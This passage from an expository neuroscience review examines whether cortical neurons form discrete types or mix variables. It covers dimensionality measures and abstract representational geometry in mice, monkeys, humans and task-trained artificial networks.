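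Thresholds can also amplify noise. If noise rotates the pair of input signals by 10 degrees, the input activity moves by a squared distance that is 1.5% of that between a red square and a blue square. In the outputs of the population with a threshold of 0, the corresponding figure is 11%, because neurons that were close to their thresholds switch on or off completely.

A neuron that mixes variables nonlinearly is also sensitive to variables that the experimenter doesn't control. Suppose part of its response depends on the product of task, object and thirst, each with a value of +1 or −1. If thirst varies from trial to trial, this part keeps changing sign and averages to zero over many trials. Any part that depends on the object alone is unaffected. One suggestion is that something similar may happen on error trials in the memory experiment, when excessive variation in irrelevant signals would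 disrupt the nonlinear responses but leave the objects easy to decode.

### Across the mouse cortex

Results from one area and one task may not generalize to the rest of the cortex. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 43 regions of the mouse cortex using public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory consortium. A visual stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mice turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. The stimulus appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others. *Nature* published the final version in 2026. The numbers below come from the preprint unless another source is named.

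Posani and colleagues looked for types of neurons by fitting a model that predicted each neuron's activity from eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. This gave each neuron eight numbers, one for how strongly it responded to each variable, which made it a point in an eight-dimensional space. They then clustered the neurons in each region and used a silhouette score to measure how much closer neurons were to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

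Such an algorithm will find clusters in any cloud of points, even one with no gaps. If many neurons respond strongly to whisking, for example, the cloud is elongated and the algorithm cuts it into sections. Posani and colleagues therefore generated artificial clouds without clusters, each with the same average, spread in every direction and number of neurons as the real one, and ran the same procedure on them. They counted a region as categorical only if its silhouette score was significantly higher than the scores of the artificial clouds.

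Only three regions passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and the upper-limb part of the primary somatosensory area. Even there the clusters were not well separated, and they did not correspond simply to sensory features. In the primary visual area, the variables that contributed most were the block, whisking, contrast and choice. Clustering weakened steadily from sensory to cognitive regions, and its strength had a correlation of −0.63 with a region's position in the cortical hierarchy.

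When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from all the regions where the test had found no clusters, clear clusters appeared. Regions differ from one another, then, even if the neurons within each region form a continuum. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute), Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, which shows clear regional blocs from a distance and a mixture of views up close. Pooling also increases the test's power by adding neurons, so the test may have missed weak clusters within individual regions.

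### From clusters to dimensions

A population made up of exact copies of four neurons has at most four dimensions, but variation within the types relaxes this limit. For clusters in random positions, Posani and colleagues derived a maximum participation ratio of

M·k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

where M is the number of conditions, k is the number of clusters and σ measures how widely neurons scatter within a cluster. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters (σ = 0), the maximum is about 3. With σ = 1 it is about 7.8.

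Posani and colleagues defined 16 conditions from four two-valued variables (stimulus side, contrast, block and whisking) and calculated the participation ratio of the average responses. The ratio was higher in regions with weaker clustering (correlation −0.75) and rose along the hierarchy from sensory to cognitive regions.

Part of the rise occurred because cognitive regions distinguished more conditions. For each region, Posani and colleagues merged conditions that a linear readout could not tell apart, repeating this until all the remaining conditions were distinguishable. This left between 5 and 16 conditions, with more in cognitive regions. They then measured shattering dimensionality on these conditions, which is the share of random balanced dichotomies that a readout could decode with at least 65% accuracy. It was above 0.9 in almost every region, sensory or cognitive.

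*Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026) describes this as maximal separability in all cortical regions and reports a data set of more than 14,000 units. The measure adjusts for what each region encodes, which makes high scores easier to reach. A region that distinguished only left from right would have two conditions left after merging and would automatically get the maximum score. The 65% threshold is also lenient, since with little noise a readout of XOR can approach 75% accuracy even on a perfect rectangle. The memory experiment provides stronger evidence on this point because it included a comparison between the recordings and simulated pure neurons with the same amount of noise.

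Random wiring might help explain why mixing is so widespread. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped produce the mouse recordings but not this analysis, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to organize because axons don't need precise targets.

### Evidence for functional types

Other experiments have found types of neurons outside the primary sensory areas. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that earlier recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rodents, a frontal area involved in evaluating outcomes, revealed clusters of neurons. According to The Transmitter, the clusters included neurons tuned to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, a senior member of Posani's team, suggests that studies reporting specialized neurons typically used a single electrode, which can miss quieter neighbours that respond to a range of things. But one of the orbitofrontal studies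 used ePAIRS, a test against chance that inspired the artificial clouds in Posani and colleagues' analysis, so the lack of such a test on one side can't fully explain the disagreement.

Salimian, Grier and Kaufman recorded nearly 40,000 neurons in the sensorimotor cortex of mice reaching for and grasping objects. They found four subpopulations with characteristic responses, and each subpopulation was spread widely across all the recorded areas. They described each neuron by features of its activity during the movement, while Posani and colleagues used the effects of eight task variables, added up over the whole trial. Neurons might form types under one description and a continuum under the other.

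A type of neuron can also have a consistent function without representing a consistent variable. In work that MIT's Picower Institute described in 2026, Yuma Osako and colleagues trained mice to judge whether two tones were the same. They identified a group of prefrontal neurons that stored the first tone during one delay and the planned action during the next. These neurons are specialized for short-term storage, but an experimenter who averaged over the whole trial would see responses to both tone and action and might classify them as mixed. Neurons in the parietal cortex appeared to store only the tone.

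Mixed activity may also contain simpler components. In *The neuronal implementation of representational geometry in primate prefrontal cortex*, Lin, Nieder and Jacob looked for components of population activity that retain links to individual neurons. They used sparse coding, in which only a few components account for any one pattern, and found disentangled components in a memory task with distractions. A population may therefore look more disorderly than it is when described with the variables an experimenter names.

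### Why the number of dimensions can rise or fall

The mouse results seem to contradict *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, which compared six cortical areas in monkeys categorizing visual stimuli. It reports that dimensionality fell progressively from sensory to intermediate to frontal cortex, as categories relevant to behaviour replaced sensory details. This fits Barrett and Miller's (2026) view that the cortex compresses sensory signals into fewer dimensions, discarding detail.

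Much of the contradiction may come from the choice of conditions. Suppose a monkey sorts 12 colours into two categories. A sensory area that encodes every colour separately could need 11 dimensions, while a frontal area that encodes only the category needs one. Suppose a second experiment tests the same frontal area in eight conditions, one for each combination of category, rule and expected reward. If the neurons mix the three variables nonlinearly, the average responses to the eight conditions could occupy as many as seven dimensions. The frontal area would look highly compressed in the first experiment and as high-dimensional as possible in the second.

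The monkey study varied visual features that sensory areas are good at distinguishing. Of the four variables in the mouse study's dimensionality analysis, only one was simply the location of the stimulus, and two, block and whisking, were not visual features. Early sensory areas may well distinguish fewer of those combinations. The definition of dimensionality also matters. If an area discards the differences between colours, the participation ratio over the colours falls. But before measuring shattering dimensionality, Posani and colleagues merge conditions that an area doesn't distinguish, so this compression does not lower the score.

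A difference between species is a less convincing explanation. Studies in monkeys have provided evidence both for high dimensionality in prefrontal cortex and for a decline in dimensionality towards it. Studies in rodents have reported both clustered and unclustered neurons, depending on the area.

Dimensionality can also change with behaviour within a single area. *Cognitive strategies shift information from single neurons to populations in prefrontal cortex* (Chiang, Wallis and Rich, 2022) found higher dimensionality in lateral prefrontal cortex when behaviour was less routine and when there was more to remember. Perich notes that activity in motor cortex has more dimensions across a broad set of movements than during the simple reaching used in older experiments. A narrow, well-practised task can therefore make an area appear simpler than it is.

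In *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code*, Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) attribute the apparent contradictions partly to inconsistent operational definitions. Agreed definitions would help show which results conflict, but the available tasks would still limit the evidence. The mice in Posani and colleagues' data had practised one relatively simple task, often for longer than they needed to learn it. In artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back to each other, complex tasks require separate groups of units but simple ones do not. Posani and colleagues therefore think that recordings from animals performing several tasks might reveal more clustering.

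## When does the brain represent a variable abstractly?

A population of neurons with mixed selectivity may or may not represent a variable abstractly, and this can change within a second. Whether researchers find an abstract code depends on the brain area, the moment in the trial and how well the subject performs the task. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with a hidden rule that changes without warning. After noticing the change, a subject can work out the right response to images not yet seen under the new rule.

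### Monkeys and a hidden rule

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to hold down a button while looking at one of four familiar images. After the image disappeared, the correct response was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. Correct responses to the other two earned nothing, but a mistake led to a short time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the rule changed with no signal. The correct response reversed for all four images, while the reward changed for only two. The table shows one assignment that fits this description.

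| Image | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Release, drink | Hold, drink |
| B | Hold, drink | Release, no drink |
| C | Release, no drink | Hold, no drink |
| D | Hold, no drink | Release, drink |

The context is the rule in force. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, one for each combination of context, action (release or hold) and value (drink or no drink). None of these three variables predicts another.

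After the rule changed, the monkeys usually made a mistake on the first trial. Once they had seen at least one image under the new rule, they scored above chance on the first presentation of the others, so they did not have to relearn each image separately. After their first success on such a presentation, they stayed at about 90% correct for the rest of the block.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons while the monkeys worked. They recorded 629 in the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and is essential for remembering events, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The last two areas are both in the frontal lobe. The main analysis used two 900-millisecond windows. The first ended 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, which is too early for these areas to respond to it, so value and action in that window refer to the previous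 trial. The second began immediately afterward, and value and action in it refer to the current trial.

| | Hippocampus | Anterior cingulate | Dorsolateral prefrontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, before the image | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Value, before the image | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Action, before the image | Decodable only | Abstract | Abstract |
| Shattering dimensionality, before the image | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
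| Context, after the image | Abstract | Weakly abstract at most | Decodable only |
| Value, after the image | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Action, after the image | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Shattering dimensionality, after the image | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Before the image, a linear readout could decode most of the 35 balanced dichotomies in every area, but very few were abstract, mainly context, value and (in the frontal areas) action. If the researchers had only checked whether conditions from the same context clustered together, they would have found an abstract context in the hippocampus alone. In the frontal areas, the conditions did not cluster by context, but the vectors from one context to the other were roughly parallel.

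Context also became more abstract as the next image approached. Once the image appeared, context was still easy to decode from dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but the readout no longer transferred.

### Combining the rule with the image

The structure of the task gives a reason for this change. In the table, the monkey should release for A and C in context 1 and for B and D in context 2, so the correct action is the exclusive-or of the context and the image's pair (A and C, or B and D). If a population arranged context and pair as a perfect rectangle, a linear readout could not choose the action. If it instead arranged context, value and action as a box, no flat boundary could separate images A and C from B and D. An area therefore needs some nonlinear mixing to make both the image and the action linearly readable.

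The recordings fit this account. Shattering dimensionality rose from 0.70–0.75 before the image to 0.88–0.89 after it, and nearly all dichotomies became decodable. In both windows, dimensionality was significantly higher than in the perfect boxes that Bernardi and colleagues simulated. As in the earlier example of a square with one corner moved out of its plane, CCGP can still be high in such a geometry if the interaction is small compared with the variables' own arrows but large compared with the noise.

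An interaction between context and image also makes the context arrows less parallel, which could explain why context stopped being abstract in the frontal areas. Bernardi and colleagues think this is likely but could not test it directly, because the image, the expected reward and the action became decodable in such quick succession that the decision was too brief for them to analyze its geometry. Their later window therefore includes activity from after the decision.

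The hippocampus kept context abstract for longest, but the decision does not appear to start there, because value and action became decodable more slowly in the hippocampus than in either frontal area. The hippocampus may maintain the rule while frontal neurons combine it with the image, but the order in which signals become decodable is only indirect evidence for this.

### What happened when the monkeys made mistakes

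If the geometry helps the monkeys choose, it should be less abstract on trials they get wrong. Bernardi and colleagues trained readouts of context on correct trials, then tested them on other correct trials and on errors, using activity from the window before the image appeared. On errors, CCGP was lower by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each frontal area. All three differences were statistically significant, but ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly. Taken at face value, these results mean that the monkeys still had the information about context when they made mistakes, but in a less useful format.

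The contrast is weaker than it looks because ordinary decoding accuracy also fell on errors, by about 7 points in the hippocampus, 6 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 5 in the anterior cingulate. In the frontal areas, this drop is nearly as large as the drop in CCGP. The drop in accuracy was not significant because the estimates were much noisier, with standard deviations of 9 to 11 points instead of 3 to 4. The data show that CCGP for context falls on errors, but not that the abstract format is affected more than the information about context.

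Both scores could also fall without any change in the geometry. Suppose a context readout is correct on 80% of trials when the monkey has the correct rule in mind, and the monkey has the wrong rule in mind on one in ten error trials. On those trials, the activity usually falls on the wrong side of the boundary, so the readout matches the true context only 20% of the time. Average accuracy on error trials is then 74%, six points lower, even though the arrangement of the eight conditions hasn't changed. Bernardi and colleagues left out the first five trials after each rule change, when this confusion is most likely. This makes the explanation less plausible but doesn't rule out later lapses.

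### Learning the rule in the human hippocampus

Recording began only after the monkeys had mastered the task, so the experiment could not show whether the geometry appears during learning. In 2024 Hristos Courellis, Juri Minxha and colleagues published a human version, *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, in *Nature*. *The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers' own account of the work, describes recordings of more than 3,000 neurons from six brain areas in 17 epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted the electrodes to find where their seizures began. Each image had a correct response, left or right, and a reward of 5 or 25 cents. Both depended on a hidden context that switched without a cue.

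Patients learned at their own pace, and only some sessions showed inference. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, which borrows the criterion for telling these sessions apart, describes it as a binomial test on the trials that come straight after the first mistake under a new rule. A session counts as showing inference if accuracy on these trials is significantly above 50%. The test can miss real inference in a short session. With 15 changes of rule, for example, a patient needs 12 correct answers to pass, and someone whose true accuracy is 75% would fail more than half the time. Some sessions in the "no inference" group may therefore contain inference. Such mislabelling would make the two groups look more alike, so it can't explain why they differed.

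They differed in the hippocampus. When patients inferred successfully, hippocampal activity represented the context, and CCGP was above chance for both context and the images. According to *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, context and the pair an image belonged to were both abstract while the image was in view. In the sessions with inference, mainly context was abstract before the image appeared. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, describes the change during learning as a transition from disordered representations to geometric structures.

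When the monkeys made errors, context could still be decoded, and the question was whether its format had changed. In the patients, however, successful sessions differed from unsuccessful ones partly in whether context was represented at all. Someone who hasn't worked out that there are two rules has no context to represent. The comparison therefore links inference to learning about the context, but it can't isolate the contribution of parallel arrows.

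Some patients were told the rules instead of discovering them by trial and error. The structure in the hippocampus was very similar either way, so the geometry doesn't require a long history of rewards and mistakes. This also makes it harder to attribute the monkeys' geometry merely to months of practice. But instructed patients also know the two contexts and can perform the inference, so this comparison doesn't separate the geometry from that knowledge either.

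### Is the hippocampus special?

The researchers saw the effect only in the hippocampus, and not in the other areas they recorded from, including the amygdala, ventral temporal cortex and medial frontal cortex. In monkeys, by contrast, both frontal areas represented context abstractly before the image appeared. The monkeys' long training may explain this difference, if an abstract code forms first in the hippocampus and reaches the frontal lobe later. The electrodes were also in different places. The patients' frontal recordings came from medial cortex, so they give little evidence about the dorsolateral area.

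A negative result also depends on how many neurons the researchers recorded. The length of a coding direction grows with the square root of the number of similar neurons, and Yang and colleagues' formula relates that length to transfer. If 400 neurons give a CCGP of 84%, then 100 neurons of the same kind, with equally parallel coding directions, would give 69%. In a noisier area, the same code might not produce a CCGP distinguishable from chance.

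Other work makes it doubtful that only the hippocampus represents variables abstractly. *Representations of common event structure in medial temporal lobe and frontoparietal cortex*, a functional MRI study of people, links inference along a shared direction to parahippocampal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and to lateral parietal cortex. According to *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, a study of mice, memory research usually assumes that the hippocampus keeps the sensory details of each experience and the cortex abstracts from them, which is almost the reverse of the human result. In rodents, new abstractions about space depend causally on medial prefrontal cortex.

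These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because an abstract representation can keep detail. In the monkey hippocampus, for example, the neurons represented context abstractly and also distinguished every image.

### One map for several moving things

The hidden rule has only two values. Chericoni and colleagues studied position, which varies continuously, in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*. They recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients who used a joystick to chase fleeing squares ("prey") around a screen. Many trials had two prey, and the patient could choose which to chase. About 29% of the neurons tracked the patient's own position, 26% the position of the prey the patient eventually caught, and 19% that of the other prey.

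Many neurons tracked more than one of these, and a statistical test found no separate groups of neurons for self and prey. The population codes for the two were still largely distinct. Ten principal components captured 71% of the variance in the neurons' maps of the patient's own position but only 12% of the variance in their maps of the chosen prey. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) point out in *The geometry of cognition* that separate readouts can coexist with a continuum of neurons that mix variables, so this kind of separation is not evidence for specialized cell types.

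Mostly distinct codes can still share a direction. In the earlier example from this experiment, a readout trained to tell left from right for the patient's own position transferred to the chosen prey (73% correct), but its output was reversed for the unchosen prey. A readout trained on where the patient was looking was 79% correct for the patient's own position and 62% for the chosen prey, but did not transfer reliably to the unchosen prey. Each readout uses only one direction in the state space, so two maps that share that direction may otherwise be nearly perpendicular.

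Complete overlap would be a disadvantage in this task because the brain has to track several positions at once, whereas in the example of the coloured shapes only one shape was in view at a time. If all the positions were encoded along the same directions, a downstream neuron would receive their sum, which would not distinguish the patient being on the left from the prey being on the left. Partial overlap allows some transfer while keeping the positions distinguishable.

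The positions were also correlated, which could produce transfer by itself. A patient chasing a prey is often on the same side of the screen as that prey. If neurons perfectly encoded the patient's own position and nothing else, and the unchosen prey were on the opposite side 68% of the time, a readout of the patient's position would be "correct" about the unchosen prey 32% of the time. This matches the value in the experiment, even though the neurons would not encode that prey's position. Chericoni and colleagues addressed the correlation with a regression model that estimates the effects of all the positions together. This control is sensible but incomplete, since the model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the neurons' actual firing rates. They also acknowledge that patients mostly looked at their own marker or at the prey they were pursuing, which ties gaze closely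 to position.

### Time, reward and pooled recordings

Cody Walters raised a similar doubt about the hidden rule in a commentary on the preprint by Bernardi and colleagues, asking how they could distinguish context from time when all the trials in one block come from the same stretch of the session. The objection is more serious for abstraction than for ordinary decoding. If a neuron's firing rate drifts as the animal gets tired or the electrode moves, its responses to all four images shift by about the same amount. This produces parallel context arrows even if the neurons don't encode the rule.

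Neither of the null models described earlier removes this problem. Shuffling individual trials destroys the drift along with everything else, and random positions for the eight conditions have no shared shift. The main protection is that each session contained many rule changes. If a firing rate rises steadily through a session, the averages for the two contexts differ by half the total rise when there are two blocks, but by only a tenth when there are ten alternating blocks. The time course is also evidence against drift, because context stopped being abstract in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when an image appeared, and a change that lasts for a whole block should not vanish at that point. This argument is less helpful for the hippocampus, where context remained abstract.

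Neurons that seem to encode value might instead encode alertness or the consequence of a mistake, because an image that promises a drink may also make the monkey more alert, and the monkey must repeat the trial after a mistake on an unrewarded image. The task separates value from context and action, but these other variables divide the eight conditions in the same way as value. Testing all 35 dichotomies can't tell them apart, because variables that make the same division get the same score. Effort is less likely to be confused with value in this task, at least if it depends on whether the monkey holds or releases the button, since both actions occur equally often with and without a drink. Distinguishing value from alertness would require more conditions, such as rewards of several sizes or an unpleasant outcome that also makes the monkey alert.

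All three experiments also combined neurons from different sessions and subjects. The human study of the hidden rule recorded 3,000 neurons from 17 patients and six areas, an average of about 30 per patient in each area. The geometry was therefore measured in a pooled population that did not exist in any single brain. Pooling can make a code look more reliable than it is, because the combined data lack the noise that neurons in one brain share. For example, if 100 neurons have average responses to two conditions that each lie a tenth of a standard deviation from the midpoint, a readout that adds up their responses is 84% accurate when their noise is independent. Accuracy drops to 62% when the noise of every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1.

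Bernardi and colleagues found similar main results in each of their two monkeys, so the pattern did not come from mixing two quite different animals. Pooling also limits the patient results, because it yields one geometry for a group of sessions and so can't show whether the people with the most parallel arrows were the best at inference.

### From correlation to cause

An experimenter has to intervene to show that the brain uses an abstract code. Mishchanchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in the ventral hippocampus*, found that mice need the ventral hippocampus to infer a hidden context. The mice performed a two-armed bandit task, repeatedly choosing between two options and working out from their wins and losses which one was currently better. The study's preprint locates the effect in area CA1, where neurons clearly distinguished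 the two contexts.

This result is stronger evidence about the hippocampus than any recording can provide, but weaker evidence about geometry, because disabling an area removes everything it does. A mouse would fail in the same way if CA1 had coded each context in a tangled format that some other area could still use. The word "abstract" in the title also refers mainly to contexts the mouse can't see, and a population can distinguish two such contexts without parallel arrows.

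A direct test would change how the information is arranged without removing any of it. For example, an experimenter might stimulate hippocampal neurons so that the context arrow for one image no longer pointed the same way as the others, while each context remained as easy to decode as before. If animals then failed to apply a new rule to that image, this would show that the parallel arrows have a causal role. Researchers can make such changes in artificial networks, but none of these experiments on brains did so.

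Without such a test, Bernardi and colleagues concede that inference in their task does not require an abstract context. A monkey could in principle memorize which response follows each possible sequence of recent trials, and so respond correctly to images it had not yet seen under the new rule without representing the rule. There are so many possible sequences that memorization is implausible as a full explanation, but after so much training it might explain part of the behaviour.

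The opposite error is also possible, because an area that fails the transfer test may still support generalization. Walters questioned whether the brain reads its own activity with linear decoders, and the hippocampal maps of position give a reason for caution. A fitted linear transformation of the code for the chosen prey predicted 92% of the variance in the code for the unchosen prey (85% for held-out positions). Yet a left-right readout trained on the chosen prey was only 26% correct for the unchosen one. A downstream area that had learned to reverse the readout's answer could still generalize from one prey to the other.

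Bernardi and colleagues suggest a behavioural experiment to test their interpretation. An animal that already knows the two contexts would learn a new cue for each, but would see each cue with only three of the four images. If the animal's brain groups the four conditions of a context in an abstract format, the animal should respond appropriately the first time the cue appears with the fourth image. Experimenters could compute CCGP for many such groupings in advance and check whether it predicts when animals generalize.

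Researchers have begun to test in mice whether neural codes extend beyond what the animal has experienced. A seminar abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre describes recordings from the medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of mice exploring a square arena. The prefrontal code for position extrapolated from explored parts of the arena to unexplored ones. These held-out places were new to the mouse as well as to the readout. It remains to be shown that the mouse uses the extrapolated code to navigate.

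## Do networks trained on tasks develop the same geometry?

Researchers choose an artificial network's inputs, outputs and training, so they can find out which of these makes a representation abstract. Between 2020 and 2024, four papers took measures used on brain recordings and applied them to small networks trained from scratch on controlled tasks. Variables that mattered for a task usually became abstract in these networks, much as they had in monkeys and people. The idea that learning several related tasks produces abstract representations comes largely from these papers, and later theory explains much of the pattern in their results.

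### Eight digits and two questions

Bernardi and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. The network had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 100 units each. The eight digits have 35 balanced dichotomies, like the eight conditions in the monkey experiment, and nothing in the images favours these two distinctions over the other 33. The researchers expected training to single out these two, so they could check whether their measures identified them.

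The measures correctly identified the two dichotomies the network was trained on. In the second hidden layer, odd-or-even and small-or-large had the highest PS and CCGP, and no other dichotomy had a CCGP significantly above chance. But a readout trained on all eight digits could solve nearly every dichotomy, with an average accuracy of 96%. If the layer had encoded only whether each digit was odd or even and small or large, the digits 1 and 3 would have shared the same point, as would 2 and 4, 5 and 7, and 6 and 8. A linear readout could then have solved only two of the 35 dichotomies. The layer's geometry was instead a compromise like the one seen in the monkeys, with a few abstract variables in a high-dimensional arrangement.

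Here the abstract variables were the network's outputs, whereas the monkeys had to discover the context for themselves. So Bernardi and colleagues trained another network on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. They used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns to predict the future reward from each possible action. Neither the inputs nor the outputs included the context. In many runs, the last layer still came to represent context abstractly before the image appeared, along with value and action. Other runs produced different geometries.

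### Many random tasks

Johnston and Fusi asked how a brain could get from a tangled sensory code to an abstract one. They described each stimulus by five continuous latent variables, the underlying quantities that generate it, such as the colour and shape of a berry. They trained a network to turn these five numbers into the activity of 500 units, with as high a participation ratio as possible while retaining enough information to recover the numbers. The code had a participation ratio of about 190, and about 4% of the units were active for any one stimulus. Linear readouts trained on half the range of stimuli did much worse on the other half.

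This code was the input to a second network, whose last hidden layer had 50 units. The second network learned a set of random yes-or-no tasks simultaneously. In each task, the correct answer is yes if a randomly weighted sum of the five variables is above zero. For a berry, the answer might be yes if 0.6 times its redness plus 0.8 times its roundness is positive.

Johnston and Fusi tested the trained network's last hidden layer in two ways. In the classifier test, which is similar to CCGP, they divided the range of stimuli in half at random, trained a linear readout on a new category in one half, and tested it in the other. In the regression test, they trained a linear readout to estimate the actual values of the variables in one half and tested it in the other. The regression score, r², is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. Small distortions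 in the geometry lower this score but hardly affect the classifier test.

With one task, the activity collapsed onto a line, and with two it mostly occupied a plane. Once there were more tasks than variables, both scores levelled off near their maximum. The regression result is more surprising, because training only indicated which side of a boundary a stimulus was on, not how far away it was. But ten boundaries at different angles narrow down a stimulus's position considerably.

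Johnston and Fusi repeated the experiment with less convenient tasks. The table gives the number of tasks at which each test first reached a high score.

| Tasks during training | Classifier above 90% correct | Regression r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only half of the stimuli | 14 | 14 |
| Each example gives the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

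The last two rows are closer to an animal's experience, since an animal learns the taste only of things it eats and rarely gets feedback on several decisions at once. Abstraction required more tasks in these cases, but not many more. After the network was trained on ten standard tasks, a readout of its representation could also learn a new task from a few examples, nearly as well as a readout given the five variables directly.

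### Where abstraction fails

The tasks so far all had flat boundaries in the space of the five variables. For a harder test, Johnston and Fusi cut the range of each variable into two or three parts, which divides the space into 32 or 243 chambers, and randomly labeled each chamber "yes" or "no". A network trained only on such grid tasks did not develop an abstract representation of the variables.

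Their explanation depends on how the answers to different tasks are related. If the weights of two flat-boundary tasks point 60 degrees apart, the correct answers agree for two-thirds of the stimuli. However many such tasks there are, the answers vary mainly along five dimensions, and training strengthens those dimensions in the hidden layer. The answers to two grid tasks are nearly unrelated, so each new task adds roughly one dimension. Vafidis and Bhargava (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, later proved that networks that classify noisy evidence optimally must develop abstract representations under certain conditions. *How are linear representations learned?* gives exact solutions for how abstraction develops during training.

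Grid tasks do little harm to abstraction when a network also learns enough flat-boundary tasks. With 15 flat-boundary tasks, the representation remained strongly abstract even after Johnston and Fusi added more than 45 grid tasks. The network could solve all the related tasks with one shared structure and add a small nonlinear component for each unrelated one. A brain might develop the distorted box seen in the monkey recordings in the same way, although Bernardi and colleagues' digit network developed a similar geometry without any grid tasks.

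Curved boundaries gave intermediate results. The classifier test stayed above chance for every degree of curvature that Johnston and Fusi tried, while the regression test was less consistent. When they used an input so folded that even a readout trained on the whole range of stimuli did badly, the classifier test still gave good results, but the regression score stayed at chance. They suggest that a brain may first have to expand a sensory code into many dimensions, so that a flat boundary can separate the stimuli, before compressing it into an abstract form.

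They also tried pictures of simple shapes and chairs that varied in position and in either size or rotation. They first passed the pictures through a network already trained to recognize objects. Neither the pixels nor that network's output represented the variables abstractly, but a few more layers trained on random tasks did. The classifier test gave strong results, and the regression test moderately good ones. The representation was fully abstract for shapes the added layers had never seen, but only partly abstract for new chairs.

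In all these experiments, the network received the correct answers during training, which animals seldom do. Johnston and Fusi therefore trained a version with reinforcement learning. One network chose the answers, and a separate network for each task learned to predict the reward. The first network learned to choose answers with a high predicted reward. It had not learned every task when training ended, but the representation was fully abstract with around ten tasks.

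### Learning rules before combining them

Training on random tasks with the same stimuli is one way to obtain parallel arrows. Ito and colleagues tried teaching a network the parts of a complicated task before the whole. Each of their 64 instructions combined a logical, a sensory and a motor rule, such as "press a button with the left index finger if both items are red". Before the brain scan, human participants practised four combinations that together covered all 12 rules. They were then correct on 84% of trials with new combinations and 88% with practised ones, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

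Each type of rule was abstract in different parts of the cortex. Sensory rules had a significant PS mainly in higher visual areas and a network that directs visual attention, logical rules mainly in frontal and parietal areas, and motor rules mainly in the cortex that controls movement and touch. For each type, these areas were a subset of those from which a readout could decode the rule. The result for motor rules may partly reflect the movements themselves, since different motor rules required different fingers.

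The artificial network had two hidden layers of 128 units. Ito and colleagues pretrained some copies on tasks with a single rule, such as matching a motor rule to the right button, and others on pairs of rules. They then tested the copies on the full task with no further training.

| Pretraining | Parallelism score | Accuracy on all 64 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest | 23% |
| Single rules | Higher | 32% |
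| Pairs of rules | Higher again | 71% |
| Single rules and pairs | No significant increase over pairs alone | 92% |

A little training on the full task made the networks more like people. After learning four combinations, a network pretrained on pairs of rules scored 87% on the other 60 combinations, compared with 29% for a network without pretraining.

Ito and colleagues conclude that abstract representations directly helped the networks generalize. PS and accuracy on the full task did rise together during the combined pretraining, with a correlation of 0.88, but almost any two measures that improve steadily during training will be correlated. The table also shows that adding single-rule tasks to the pairs raised accuracy by more than 20 points without significantly changing PS. Parallel arrows may well help, but something else the networks learned must have mattered too.

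This experiment also gave the network an easier starting point than Johnston and Fusi's did. Each rule had its own input unit, so changing "both" to "either" switched one unit off and another on, whatever the other two rules were. The arrows were therefore perfectly parallel in the input, apart from the noise that Ito and colleagues added when they measured PS. The network had to keep the arrows parallel through its hidden layers while learning to combine the rules, but it did not have to discover the rules in a tangled code.

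In a version with three hidden layers, PS was highest in the first layer for sensory rules, in the second for logical rules, and in the last two for motor rules. Ito and colleagues matched these layers to sensory, association and motor cortex, where PS for the corresponding rules was also highest. The match is suggestive but coarse, since it compares only three stages in each system, uses rescaled scores, and involves a network that had to turn sensory inputs into button presses.

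### Two monkeys with different geometries

The task alone does not determine the geometry. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, by Valeria Fascianelli and colleagues, describes two monkeys that performed the same task equally well but had different geometries. On each trial, a cue signalled whether the monkey should look at the same target as on the previous trial ("stay") or the other one ("shift"). The cue for "stay" was either a vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square, and the cue for "shift" was either a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square.

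Fascianelli and colleagues recorded neurons from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two equally accurate monkeys, 289 from one and 262 from the other. During the last 300 milliseconds of the cue, Monkey 1's neurons represented the cue's shape (rectangle or square) abstractly, while its rule could be decoded but was not abstract. In Monkey 2, the rule was abstract, and a linear readout could not decode the shape across all conditions. A readout could still tell rectangles from squares when given two conditions at a time, so the shape was present in the neurons' activity.

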